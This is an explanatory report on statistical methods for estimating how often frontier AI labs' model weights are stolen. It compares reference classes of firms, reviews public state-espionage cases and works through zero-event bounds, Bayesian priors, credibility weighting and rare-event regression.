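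A statistical test can show whether two classes deserve separate rates. A University of Kent blog post describes a proposal by Cheng, a legal scholar, to choose between reference classes with Akaike's Information Criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each number it has to estimate:

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of estimated rates and $L$ is the probability of the observed data under the model. The model with the lower AIC is preferred. For the two industries, one shared rate would be 89 incidents in 2,689 firms, or 3.3%. Giving each industry its own rate raises $2\ln L$ by about 4.3 and adds 2 to the penalty, so the AIC is about 2.3 lower with separate rates. This small difference shows only that the two industries probably differ, not which of them a lab resembles.

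Incident rates differ much more by revenue than by industry, which fits Gallagher's findings. To account for both, we would need the rate for information firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, which SecurityScorecard doesn't publish. If the information firms had the same mix of revenues as the whole study, about 39 of them would be that large. At a rate of 9.9%, they would have had about four incidents, which gives an interval for the rate of 4% to 24%. Multiplying the effects of revenue and industry would give a rate of 15.7%, but this would count some of the risk twice if information firms also tend to be larger than average.

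The trade-off has a simple form. If $g$ is the gap between a class's true rate $p$ and the lab's own, and the class has $n$ firms, the expected squared error of the borrowed rate is

$$g^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

A narrower class should reduce the first term but increases the second. The second term corresponds to an error of about 4.8 percentage points for the 39 large information firms and 1.0 for all 955 large firms. Even if the 39 firms had the same true rate as the lab, the 955 would give the better estimate unless their true rate differed from the lab's by more than about 4.7 points. The broader class is probably the better choice here, at least for predicting ordinary incidents.

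Signals suffer more than rates do when a class shrinks. In the band from $500 million to $1 billion, SecurityScorecard named no top signal and put the result down to "statistical noise", despite about 52 incidents. With that many, a signal has to rank roughly 58% of pairs correctly before it stands out from chance, by the standard error formula for rank-biserial correlations. Across the whole study, about 53% is enough. For the information sector's 25 incidents, the threshold is about 62%. (SecurityScorecard's allowance for testing many signals at once raises all three.)

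Patching speed was among the top signals in professional services but not in the information industry, where the only top signals were endpoint security and the reputation of internet addresses. This difference may not mean that patching matters less at companies like the labs. A signal that ranked 59% of pairs correctly would probably show up in professional services and not in information simply because information had fewer incidents. SecurityScorecard found the different orderings unsurprising given the small samples, and noted that some of the industry results were not statistically significant.

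### Six candidate classes

All of these subgroups consist of insured firms with mostly ordinary incidents. To study theft of model weights, an analyst could instead look for companies that, like labs, protect similar assets from similar attackers. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Class | Most valuable secrets | Main attackers | Defences | Known thefts of those secrets | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
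| AI developers | Model weights | From amateurs to states | Very uneven | One or two | Patchy, often voluntary |
| Software firms | Source code, signing keys | Mostly criminals, some states | Uneven | Many, few by states | Better for personal data than for code |
| Cloud providers | Customers' data, signing keys | Criminals and states | Strong | A few | Fairly good when customers suffer |
| Chip makers | Designs, production methods | States, rivals and insiders | Strong on site, weaker at suppliers | A few, often by insiders | Mostly court cases and press reports |
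| Defence contractors | Weapon designs | States | Government sets a minimum | Probably many | To the government, mostly in private |
| Known espionage targets | Any of these | States | Uneven | At least one each | Only cases that surfaced |

AI developers hold the kind of asset that frontier labs need to protect, but they have had almost no known breaches. The clearest case is the breach of NovelAI, a small company whose defences may have had little in common with those of Anthropic or Google. Software firms have suffered many breaches, but mostly by criminals rather than states.

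Cloud providers are a better match on defences, since they run large data centres with specialist security teams. But there are few big ones, and some of them also train frontier models or host the labs that do, so an analyst who compares the labs with cloud providers is partly comparing the labs with themselves.

Chip makers are perhaps the closest match on motive. States want chip designs for industrial and military reasons, and an employee who leaves with the files can do as much damage as an outside attacker. But a thief needs an advanced factory to make much use of a stolen design, and only enough computers to use stolen model weights. A state might therefore try harder to steal weights, so the theft rate for chip designs could be too low for AI labs.

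State attackers constantly target defence contractors. US contractors that handle sensitive military information must report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours, so the government may hold more useful records on them than exist for any other class of firm considered here. Outsiders can't see most of these records. If officials published how many contractors reported a theft and how many were required to report, those figures would be a better starting point for a lab's baseline than any insurance study.

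No class of firms is best on every count. An analyst could take the baseline from a class that faces the same kinds of attackers as frontier labs and the signal weights from one with enough breaches to estimate them, or mix several classes, provided the analyst reports where each number came from.

### What states have taken from other companies

Public cases of state espionage show that well-defended technology companies lose valuable files. Six of the best-known cases are below. Most come from company announcements, and the Dutch newspaper *NRC* reported the theft from the chip maker NXP.

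| Company | What the intruders took | State linked to the theft | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Intellectual property, reportedly including password-system software | China | January 2010 |
| RSA | Secret data behind its login tokens | China, according to a US official | March 2011 |
| Microsoft | A signing key, which gave access to other organisations' email | China | July 2023 |
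| NXP | Chip designs | China | November 2023 |
| Microsoft | Some source code | Russia | March 2024 |
| F5 | Source code and details of unfixed flaws | Unnamed by F5 | October 2025 |

The victims of these thefts could repair more of the damage than a lab could after the theft of its model weights. Microsoft could cancel the signing key and RSA could replace its customers' login tokens, but a lab can't disable a stolen copy of its weights.

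The cases also suggest that espionage takes longer to become public than the labs' known incidents did. According to *NRC*, the intruders entered NXP's network in late 2017, about six years before the breach became public. A US government review in 2024 found that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the intruders had obtained its key. After discovering its breach, F5 waited about two months to disclose it, with the Justice Department's agreement.

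Such a list gives only a very uncertain rate of theft, because nobody knows how many companies could have been on it or how many years each was at risk. It contains six thefts in the 16 years from 2010 to 2025. If 50 companies were at risk throughout, there are 800 firm-years and the rate is 0.75% a year. With 500 companies, it is 0.075%. If only a third of thefts ever became public, both rates triple. The possible rates therefore run from 0.075% to 2.25%, a factor of 30, before any disagreement about which cases to include.

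The number of companies counted affects the estimated breach rate. Google said that the attackers in its case had targeted at least 20 other large companies, and only a few of those confirmed it publicly. An analyst who counts only the companies known to have lost something gets a rate of 100%, because companies without a known loss are left out.

A list of victims can still help set signal weights. An analyst could draw a sample of similar companies with no known theft and compare their signals with the victims'. Medical researchers use this design, called a case-control study, for rare diseases. If half the victims and a fifth of the comparison companies patched slowly, the odds ratio would be (0.5/0.5) ÷ (0.2/0.8), or 4. The size of the comparison sample doesn't affect this result, so the analyst doesn't need to know how many companies were at risk. Without that number, however, the study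 can't give a baseline. Six thefts at five companies would also leave a very large margin of error, and undiscovered thefts among the comparison companies would distort the odds ratio.

### When a relative risk carries over

Data from firms that are breached more or less often than frontier labs can still show how much a given weakness raises the risk. Suppose slow patching raises the yearly chance of a breach from 1% to 2% at ordinary firms and from 5% to 10% at labs. The base rates differ fivefold, but the relative risk is 2 for both groups. An analyst could then use the relative risk from ordinary firms and estimate the labs' base rate from another source.

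A relative risk of 4 can't carry over to labs whose chance of a breach is already 30%, because that would imply a 120% chance. An odds ratio of 4 gives 63%, which is at least possible. An analyst should borrow the odds ratio rather than the relative risk when the labs' baseline might be high.

The larger question is whether a signal predicts breaches by the same kinds of attackers that the labs face. Suppose criminals breach 2% of firms that patch quickly and 8% of those that patch slowly, while a capable state that targets a firm has a separate 20% chance of getting in, however quickly the firm patches.

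| Firms | Quick patching | Slow patching | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only criminals attack | 2% | 8% | 4 |
| A capable state also attacks | 21.6% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary mix, 1% of firms targeted by a state | 2.2% | 8.2% | 3.7 |

An analyst who studied ordinary firms would find a relative risk of 3.7 and a signal weight of about 1.4. If states target every lab, the right weight for breaches at labs is about 0.26, or zero if only breaches by states are counted.

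Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a causal effect measured in one population can be carried over to another. In one of their examples, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and researchers want its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, the researchers can average the Los Angeles effects using New York's ages:

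$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

For patching, $y$ is a breach, $x$ is patching speed and $z$ is the attacker class, a category based on the attacker's resources and skill. $P$ refers to ordinary firms and $P^*$ to labs. $do(x)$ means that someone sets the patching speed, as in an experiment, so the formula describes the effect of patching. If states targeted half the labs, the chance of a breach would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 21.6% = 11.8% with quick patching and 17.2% with slow patching, a relative risk of 1.5.

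The formula requires that, once patching speed and attacker class are fixed, no other difference between ordinary firms and labs affects the chance of a breach. To check this, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then mark every variable that may arise differently in the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that it arises the same way in both.

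What an analyst can borrow depends on where the marks fall. A mark on patching speed alone is harmless, so it doesn't matter if labs simply patch faster than retailers. A mark on attacker class requires the reweighting described above. If breaches happen differently at labs, for instance because the model weights sit behind barriers that ordinary firms don't have, the mark falls on the outcome. Reweighting other firms' records then can't recover the whole effect, and the analyst needs data on breaches at labs, which hardly exist.

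### Patching speed and insider controls

Patching speed meets these conditions only in part. Reweighting requires separate estimates of its effect on attacks by criminals and by states, but the incident reports that Liu and colleagues used included only 16 cases of espionage. Technical knowledge can fill some of the gap. Fast patching should stop attackers who rely on known flaws, including some states. It does little against an attacker who exploits a flaw nobody else has found, and nothing against an employee who already has access.

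Slow patching is also partly a symptom of other weaknesses, and symptoms are a poor basis for applying one group's results to another. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with language skill, which varies with age but doesn't itself change how people respond to a treatment. If people acquire the skill earlier in New York than in Los Angeles, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with equal skill are likely to differ in age, and therefore in their response to the treatment. Similarly, a retailer and a lab that patch equally slowly may have very different security teams.

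Bitsight measures how many of an organisation's systems have important flaws and how quickly it fixes them, according to Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings*. The systems visible from outside may be a fair sample of all of a retailer's systems, but not of a lab's.

Pearl and Bareinboim add that data on the skill, the treatment and the outcome can't show whether the two cities differ in age or only in how people acquire the skill, and each case needs a different formula. Similarly, more records of patching speeds and breaches wouldn't show why a particular lab patches slowly. An analyst would have to find out, because the usual weight given to slow patching suits a lab with an overstretched team better than one that delays some updates on purpose.

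Insider controls raise different problems. The studies based on outside scans offer no relative risk for them. Chip makers or defence contractors would be a more natural source, if they released their records. Suppose they did, and that the yearly chance of an insider theft was 1% at companies where hundreds of employees could copy the most valuable files, and 0.1% where fewer than 20 could. Suppose also that a strict approval rule brings 80% of chip makers down to the smaller group, and that without the rule all of them would have the larger one. The rule then cuts their average risk from 1% to

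$$0.8 \times 0.1\% + 0.2 \times 1\% = 0.28\%$$

At labs, where many researchers work with the model weights every day, the same rule might succeed in only 30% of cases, which would leave an average risk of 0.73%. The rule's signal weight would be about −1.3 at chip makers and −0.3 at labs. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for such cases combines the chip makers' risk at each group size with the group sizes that labs actually reach, which an analyst can count without waiting for a theft.

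This works only if the risk at a given group size is the same in both industries, and if no hidden factor influences both whether a lab adopts the rule and how large the group is. A state that tried harder to recruit lab employees would break the first condition. A lab that adopted the rule because it already had a small, disciplined team would break the second.

Publishing such a score could also weaken the link. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of cholesterol. Once it was known to predict heart disease, drug makers would rush to sell products that lowered it, and researchers would have to reassess how those products affected the disease itself. A lab that wanted a better score could shorten its access list by letting colleagues share an account. Just as many people could copy the model weights, and it would be harder to tell afterwards who had copied them.

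## Estimating rates and signal weights from few or no events

After choosing which other companies to learn from, an analyst still has to combine their history with the labs' own short record. If the analyst has watched six labs for four years and confirmed no theft of model weights, that record covers 24 lab-years. The three leading labs alone would supply about 12, and a wider set of nine would supply 36. The observed rate of theft is zero, but that doesn't mean the risk is zero.

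### What 24 clean lab-years rule out

If every lab-year carries the same independent chance $p$ of a theft, the chance that all 24 pass without one is $(1-p)^{24}$. That is 62% if $p$ is 2%, 29% if it is 5%, and 8% if it is 10%. A clean record would therefore be unremarkable even if one lab in 20 had its model weights stolen each year.

The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

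$$(1-p)^{24} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/24} \approx 11.7\%$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside*, derived the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, so the limit is roughly $3/n$ for $n$ clean lab-years. This approximation is called the rule of three, and here it gives 3/24, or 12.5%. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the general form, $-\ln(\alpha)/n$, where $\alpha$ is the risk of error that the analyst accepts.

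The exact limit depends heavily on the confidence level, rising from 6.5% at 80% confidence to 17.5% at 99%. Carter and Woolson thought lower confidence levels reasonable for pilot studies, because a larger trial would follow and catch mistakes. The labs have no comparable follow-up, so a low level is harder to justify for them.

The 11.7% limit comes from a method that sets limits too low at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 11.7%. To assign a probability to the rate itself, the analyst needs a view, formed before observation began, of which rates were plausible.

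The limit falls slowly as clean years accumulate. Six labs would need 59 clean lab-years, or almost ten years, to bring it below 5%, and 299 lab-years, or about 50 years, to bring it below 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) points out that a clean run can support the claim that a rate is below a stated tolerance but can never show that the rate is zero.

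A lab might want separate limits for theft by insiders, by criminals and by states. Each count is zero over the same 24 lab-years, so each limit is 11.7%, not a third of that. The total count is also zero, so the limit for all three combined is 11.7% too, not the 35% that comes from adding the separate limits.

### From a limit to an estimate

An insurer setting a premium needs an expected number of thefts, and the upper limit is a poor substitute. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a case in which the upper limit, though meant to be cautious, made a disorder look less likely than the best estimate did. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate was at most 3 in 13,000. With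 that rate, and a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000, she had about a 2% chance of having it. With the paper's best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, her chance was about 5%.

A lab could repeat this mistake with an alarm for bulk copying of model weights. If the alarm has never gone off by accident but the security team assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate, the first real alarm becomes easier to ignore.

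Winkler and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior distribution (a statement of how plausible each rate was before the data) and updates it. For a rate of rare events, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution. Gamma($a$, $b$) works like an earlier record of $a$ thefts in $b$ lab-years. After $r$ thefts in $n$ further lab-years it becomes Gamma($a+r$, $b+n$), and the estimated rate is its mean:

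$$\frac{a+r}{b+n}$$

An analyst who doesn't want to borrow evidence from elsewhere might use the Jeffreys prior, which gives an answer that doesn't depend on the scale used to express the rate. It is equivalent to adding half a theft and no lab-years to the data, so the estimate is 0.5/24, or 2.1% per lab-year. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, is equivalent to adding one theft and no lab-years, and gives 4.2%.

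The analyst might instead judge from other companies that the rate is about 5%, with about as much confidence as if it came from one theft in 20 lab-years. The prior is then Gamma(1, 20), which puts 90% of its probability between about 0.3% and 15%. After 24 lab-years without a theft, the estimate falls to 1/44, or 2.3%.

| Method | After no theft | After one theft |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0% | 4.2% |
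| Jeffreys prior | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Flat prior | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Borrowed prior, Gamma(1, 20) | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Exact 95% upper limit | 11.7% | 18.3% |

One theft would triple the estimate under the Jeffreys prior and double it under the borrowed one. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should say beforehand how much a single event would change it, or the jump will look like an overreaction.

The Jeffreys and flat priors give estimates that differ by a factor of two, although both are meant to add no information. In a closely related model, Winkler and colleagues found that the 95% upper value after 20 trials with no events ranged from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on which supposedly neutral prior they used. They concluded that no analysis of a zero count is objective and that analysts do better to use what they already know. Atwood (2014) likewise reports that when a component has never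 failed, data from similar equipment often give more accurate results than neutral priors do.

The borrowed prior and the Jeffreys prior nearly agree in the table partly by luck. The public espionage cases gave a range of 0.075% to 2.25% a year, well below the borrowed prior's mean of 5%. A Gamma(1, 100) prior, with a mean of 1%, gives an estimate of 0.8% after 24 clean lab-years. The firmness of the prior matters as much as its mean. Gamma(5, 100) also has a mean of 5%, but it gives an estimate of 4.0% after the same 24 lab-years. Gamma(0.5, 10) has the same mean but is otherwise about as vague as the Jeffreys prior, and it gives 1.5%.

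The main objection to borrowing is that a lab or its critics could pick the prior that gives the answer they want. Gelman (2017), a statistician, responded to a similar worry by saying that analysts should leave a "paper trail" for every modelling choice, including the conventional ones. He blamed some false claims about beauty and the sex of babies on a flat prior, which ignored a large literature showing that sex ratios hardly vary. Even honest analysts can choose a bad prior, because they tend to be overconfident, according to guidance from FAO, the UN's food agency. For example, they may rule out everything beyond some range. A prior that ruled out rates above 5% would keep the estimate below 5% however many thefts came to light.

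### Thefts that never become known

The calculations so far assume that the analyst would have learned of any theft. When a study reports that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long. For the labs, it is clear how many were observed and for how long, but not how thoroughly anyone looked for thefts.

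If a share $d$ of thefts becomes known, then $n$ lab-years of watching tell the analyst as much as $dn$ lab-years with perfect detection. With $d$ at 30%, the 24 lab-years shrink to 7.2, and the upper limit becomes

$$\frac{3}{0.3 \times 24} \approx 0.42 \text{ thefts per lab-year}$$

At that rate a lab would have a 34% chance of at least one theft in a year. The Jeffreys estimate rises from 2.1% to 6.9%. The borrowed prior gives 1/27.2, or 3.7%, instead of 2.3%. As detection gets worse, this last estimate climbs back towards the prior's 5% and stops there, because a record that would have looked the same with or without thefts teaches nothing. (The 5% has to refer to all thefts. If it came from publicly known thefts at other companies, it needs its own correction.)

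Delays in discovery further reduce the effective number of lab-years. Suppose 30% of thefts are eventually discovered, but only 5% in the year they happen, 15% by the end of the next year and 25% by the end of the year after that. The four years then count as 6 × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.30), or 4.5 lab-years, and the limit rises to 0.67.

The 30% share of thefts that surface is uncertain, and using an average share gives a lower limit on the theft rate than averaging over the possible shares. If the share is equally likely to be 10%, 30% or 60%, the average is 33%, which gives a limit of 0.37 thefts per lab-year. Finding the rate at which the average chance of a clean record is 5% gives 0.80, because a clean record is plausible even at a high theft rate if only one theft in ten surfaces. Uncertainty about false reports matters much less. *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters*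 shows that in a Bayesian analysis of a counting experiment, the expected number of false events does not affect the result when the count is zero. An analyst with no confirmed theft can therefore set aside false rumours and concentrate on estimating what share of thefts would surface.

Medicines regulators advise against using uncorrected report rates for side effects that trials never found, and the same caution applies to public reports of breaches at labs. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators prefer the rule of three to rates based on voluntary reports, even though it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. The rule of three is only safe if somebody was watching the patients, so for labs it needs the detection correction first.

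### Labs that can fail together

Treating 24 lab-years as 24 separate trials also overstates the evidence. Labs share cloud providers, business software and contractors, and in 2026 attackers or testers reached two AI companies through their suppliers. Take the extreme case in which the only way to steal model weights is through one supplier that all six labs use. A breach there would expose all of them at once, so the record contains four trials, one for each year. The upper limit is then

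$$1 - 0.05^{1/4} \approx 53\%$$

The right answer lies somewhere between the extremes. Survey statisticians divide the sample size by $1 + (m-1)\rho$ when respondents come in groups of $m$ and answers within a group have a correlation of $\rho$. With six labs and a correlation of 0.2, the 24 lab-years count as 12 independent ones, and the limit is about 22%. This is a rough guide, because nobody can measure $\rho$ from data with no events.

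Attackers create the same problem, because a state that decides to go after frontier models will probably try several labs in the same year, and may leave all six alone in a year when it has other priorities. Years at the same lab also resemble each other, because its network and much of its staff carry over. Four years of data from one lab are therefore weaker evidence about labs in general than one year from each of four labs. All of these figures also depend on attackers trying equally hard every year, which they may not do.

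Dependence also changes how to count thefts. If intruders took model weights from three labs through one supplier, updating the borrowed prior with three thefts would give 4/44, or 9.1%, while counting them as one campaign would give 4.5%. The higher figure reflects how many labs lost weights, and the lower one is closer to how often attackers find a way in. An insurer that covers all six labs needs both, because one campaign could produce six claims.

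### Mixing the labs' record with other companies'

The borrowed prior has already mixed two sources of evidence, and writing the mixture out shows how much each contributed. The estimate $(a+r)/(b+n)$ equals

$$Z \times \text{labs' own rate} + (1-Z) \times \text{borrowed rate}, \qquad Z = \frac{n}{n+k}$$

where $k$ is the prior's $b$. With 24 lab-years and a $k$ of 20, $Z$ is 0.55, so the labs' own record supplies slightly more than half of the estimate. The Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann derived this formula in the 1960s for insurers whose customers have short claims histories. Actuaries call $Z$ the credibility of a customer's own data. Statisticians call the general idea partial pooling, because it lies between treating the labs as a separate case ($Z$ = 1) and treating them as typical members of the larger group ($Z$ = 0).

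In Bühlmann's theory $k$ is a ratio. Its numerator is how much a group's results vary from year to year by luck, and its denominator is how much the true rates vary from one group to another. For rare events the numerator is close to the average rate, so

$$k \approx \frac{\text{average rate}}{\text{variance of true rates between groups}}$$

Suppose large technology firms that are attractive targets for states have had eight thefts of their most valuable files in 400 firm-years, a rate of 2% a year. If true rates differ between groups with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, then $k$ is 0.02/0.02², or 50. The labs' record has a credibility of 24/74, or 0.32, and the estimated rate for the labs is 0.68 × 2%, or 1.4% a year. The next table shows how the estimate changes with the assumed standard deviation.

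| Standard deviation of true rates | $k$ | $Z$ | Estimate after no theft | Estimate after one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 200 | 0.11 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 2 points | 50 | 0.32 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 4 points | 12.5 | 0.66 | 0.7% | 3.4% |

An analyst who thinks labs are much like other technology firms should barely change the estimate after a first theft, while one who thinks labs may be very different should raise it fivefold. Both updates are consistent with the same 24 lab-years of data. With ten times the data (240 lab-years and ten thefts), the top and bottom rows would give 3.2% and 4.1%, so the choice of $k$ would matter less.

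Engineers who study equipment failures face the same choice, and they often estimate $k$ from the data. In *Empirical Bayes Methodology for Estimating Equipment Failure Rates with Application to Power Generation Plants*, Hutchison, Quigley and colleagues start from a distribution of failure rates and use each plant's own record to refine the estimate for that plant. This method needs plants whose records differ. If they differ no more than chance would explain, the fitted distribution can collapse to a single point, as described in Idaho National Laboratory's *The Empirical Bayes Analysis as Implemented in RADS is Described Below*. Every plant then gets the pooled rate, regardless of its own record. Six labs with no thefts have identical records, so the analyst can't use them to estimate how much the labs differ, and has to estimate $k$ from other industries or choose it by judgement.

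A published score should therefore include the estimate for several values of $k$, as in the table, and the value at which a decision would change. If a government would act on a yearly risk above 1%, the estimate after no theft stays below that threshold only when $k$ is under 24. That corresponds to true rates that differ by more than about 2.9 points between groups, which is more than the average rate itself. People can debate whether groups differ that much without knowing any statistics. The borrowed rate also needs its own range. Eight thefts in 400 firm-years are consistent with yearly rates from 0.9% to 3.9%, and that range doesn't account for differences between the firms and labs.

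The formula also works for a single lab. With a $k$ of 50, a lab's four clean years have a credibility of 4/54 and lower its estimate from 2% to 1.85%, so never having lost its model weights justifies only a small insurance discount.

### How many thefts a signal weight needs

Estimating a signal weight takes far more events than estimating a rate, because the analyst has to compare the thefts at labs that have the signal with those at labs that don't. Suppose labs that patch slowly account for half of all lab-years and have twice the risk. They will then suffer two-thirds of the thefts instead of half. The number of thefts needed to tell two-thirds from a half is approximately

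$$D = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{s(1-s)\,(\ln RR)^2}$$

Here $s$ is the share of lab-years with the signal and $RR$ is the relative risk. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If $RR$ is 2 and $s$ is 0.5, $D$ is about 65 thefts. The last column below shows how long six labs would take to accumulate $D$ thefts if the rate were 5% a year and every theft became known.

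| Relative risk | Thefts needed, signal in half of lab-years | Thefts needed, signal in a fifth | Years for six labs, signal in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 191 | 298 | 637 |
| 2 | 65 | 102 | 217 |
| 3.2 | 23 | 36 | 77 |
| 4.8 | 13 | 20 | 43 |

Marsh McLennan found a relative risk of 4.8 between the worst and best bands of Bitsight's ratings. Even that contrast, the strongest in the study, would take decades to confirm at the labs. Labs without thefts barely affect the formula's result. For this reason, King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, recommend case-control studies and suggest putting the effort saved on data collection into measuring better variables. In their dataset, only 1,042 of 303,814 observations were of pairs of countries at war.

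For weight theft, interviewing 20 comparison companies about who can copy their most valuable files may therefore be more useful than scanning 12,000 from outside. The comparison companies must be ones where a theft would also have come to light. King and Zeng illustrate the problem with a study that takes its cancer patients from a hospital and its healthy people from the general population, so its results partly reflect who seeks medical care.

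### When every theft falls on one side

With few thefts, logistic regression can fail to give a finite signal weight. Suppose that eight of the 24 lab-years involved slow patching, and that the only two thefts both occurred in those eight. The other 16 had no thefts, so the relative risk has a zero in its denominator. The regression's fit keeps improving as the signal weight grows, and the software stops at some arbitrary large number. This problem, called separation, doesn't show that slow patching is dangerous, because if patching speed made no difference, both thefts would still fall in those eight lab-years about 10% of the time.

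*The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists some ways around an empty comparison group, such as reporting only the difference in risk, adding a small number to each count, or using Bayesian methods. The usual remedy in regression is a method devised by the statistician David Firth, which adds a penalty that keeps signal weights finite. With one yes-or-no signal, it amounts to adding half a lab-year to each of the four counts:

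$$\frac{2.5/6.5}{0.5/16.5} \approx 12.7$$

Firth's method replaces the infinite estimate for slow patching with a finite signal weight of 2.5. The new estimate is nearly as uninformative, because its 95% interval runs roughly from −0.6 to 5.7, which means slow patching might halve the odds of theft or multiply them by 300.

It also distorts the probabilities. The added half-counts contain as many thefts as non-thefts, which pulls every prediction towards 50%. In this example the average predicted risk becomes 11.2%, although the observed rate is 8.3%. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, measured the effect in simulations with ten variables and at least 20 expected events. The average prediction was up to 19.4% too high. Their rough formula for the average is

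$$\frac{D + (q+1)/2}{N + q + 1}$$

for $D$ events, $q$ signals and $N$ observations. With ten signals and 24 clean lab-years it gives 15.7%, a risk that comes entirely from the method's invented observations.

Puhr and colleagues propose two corrections. One keeps Firth's signal weights and refits only the baseline, so that the average prediction matches the observed rate. In the patching example, this gives slow patchers a 21% risk and the others 2%. The other adds a variable that marks which observations are invented. Both improved individual predictions as well as the average. But if there have been no thefts, matching the observed rate means predicting zero risk, so the baseline for labs still has to come from a prior. Allison suggests in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* that there is a case for always using Firth's kind of penalty. That is reasonable if only the signal weights are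 needed, but a risk score also has to give probabilities.

King and Zeng warn of the opposite error, that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events. In a simple case, their formula implies that the estimated baseline is too low by about $1/(2D)$ on the log-odds scale, where $D$ is the number of thefts. With two thefts in 100 lab-years, that is 0.25, enough to make a true risk of 2% look like 1.6%. They also recommend averaging each prediction over the uncertainty in the estimated signal weights, which would raise a prediction of 2% to about 2.5% here. However, the standard error of the baseline in this example is about 0.7, so the bias they correct is much smaller than the remaining noise.

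King and Zeng preferred that second step because it gave smaller errors in their simulations, but Puhr and colleagues found that it did worst in almost every setting and overstated the average risk by up to 38.8%. The results may differ partly because King and Zeng's main simulations used one variable with a strong effect, while Puhr and colleagues used ten with weaker or no effects, and the bias grows with the number of variables. A score with a dozen signals is closer to Puhr and colleagues' case.

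### Shrinking towards something sensible

Another way to handle scarce data is ridge regression, which pulls all the signal weights towards zero by penalising the sum of their squares. In Puhr and colleagues' simulations, it predicted individual risks more accurately than every other method in all but one setting. But it overstated small risks and understated large ones, so it would make the safest labs look riskier than they are and the weakest look safer. In their example of 440 heart operations with 16 complications, the estimated odds ratio for one type of surgery was 5.66 with ordinary regression and 3.1 with ridge regression. The choice of method nearly halved the estimate even with 16 events, which is more than anyone has for theft of model weights.

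If other companies' records are available, an analyst could pull the patching weight towards a value borrowed from them, which makes more sense than pulling it towards zero. Suppose the borrowed signal weight is 0.7, which doubles the odds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 to allow for differences between labs and other companies. The labs' own estimate is 2.5, with a standard error of 1.6. Averaging the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, gives about 0.86, or an odds ratio of 2.4. The borrowed value gets roughly nine-tenths of the weighting. This is partial pooling applied to a signal weight instead of a rate, and the assumed standard deviation of 0.5 has the same role that $k$ had before.

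An analyst who tests 20 useless, unrelated signals at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant. Dividing the significance level by 20 lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of thefts needed to detect a relative risk of 2 from 65 to about 124. When data are scarce, real effects that reach significance also tend to be overestimated. With 13 thefts and a signal present in half of lab-years, only a measured relative risk of about 3 or more reaches significance, so a signal that truly doubles the risk would either be missed or enter the score at about 3 or more.

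Creating artificial events doesn't make up for a lack of real ones. In *Forecasting Cyber Attacks with Imbalanced Data Sets and Different Time Granularities*, Okutan, Yang and McConky (2018) improved a classifier's forecasts by generating synthetic examples of rare attacks on one company. Such examples can help a classifier detect a pattern in existing cases, but 100 synthetic thefts modelled on two real ones provide no more evidence than those two.

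### Equal weights and expert weights

When so few events are available, it may be better not to fit signal weights at all. In "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed predictions of such things as students' grades and psychiatric diagnoses. He called a linear model improper if its weights were not chosen to best fit the data but set some other way, for example by making them all equal. Models with equal weights generally beat the experts' own judgement, and they predicted new cases about as well as regression did.

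A rough calculation shows why this could hold for labs. Take ten unrelated signals, each present in half of lab-years. Five have a true signal weight of 0.4 and five have one of 1.2. A score that simply counts the signals has a correlation of 0.89 with the true score, even though some signals deserve three times the weight of others. Fitted signal weights have random errors of about $2/\sqrt{D}$ each, so the fitted score's correlation with the true one is roughly

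$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{8 + 40/D}}$$

where 8 is the sum of the squared true weights. That comes to 0.71 with five thefts, 0.85 with 13, 0.89 with 20 and 0.96 with 65. Equal weighting wins until about 20 thefts are on record. The formula probably flatters the fitted score at the low end, where separation would often stop the regression from working.

Weights chosen by experts can improve on equal weights if the experts know which signals are much stronger than the rest. Dawes also found that a linear model fitted to an expert's past ratings tended to predict better than the expert did, because the model applies the same weights every time. An analyst could ask security specialists to rate several dozen imaginary labs, fit signal weights to the ratings, and use those weights as starting values that change only gradually as real data come in.

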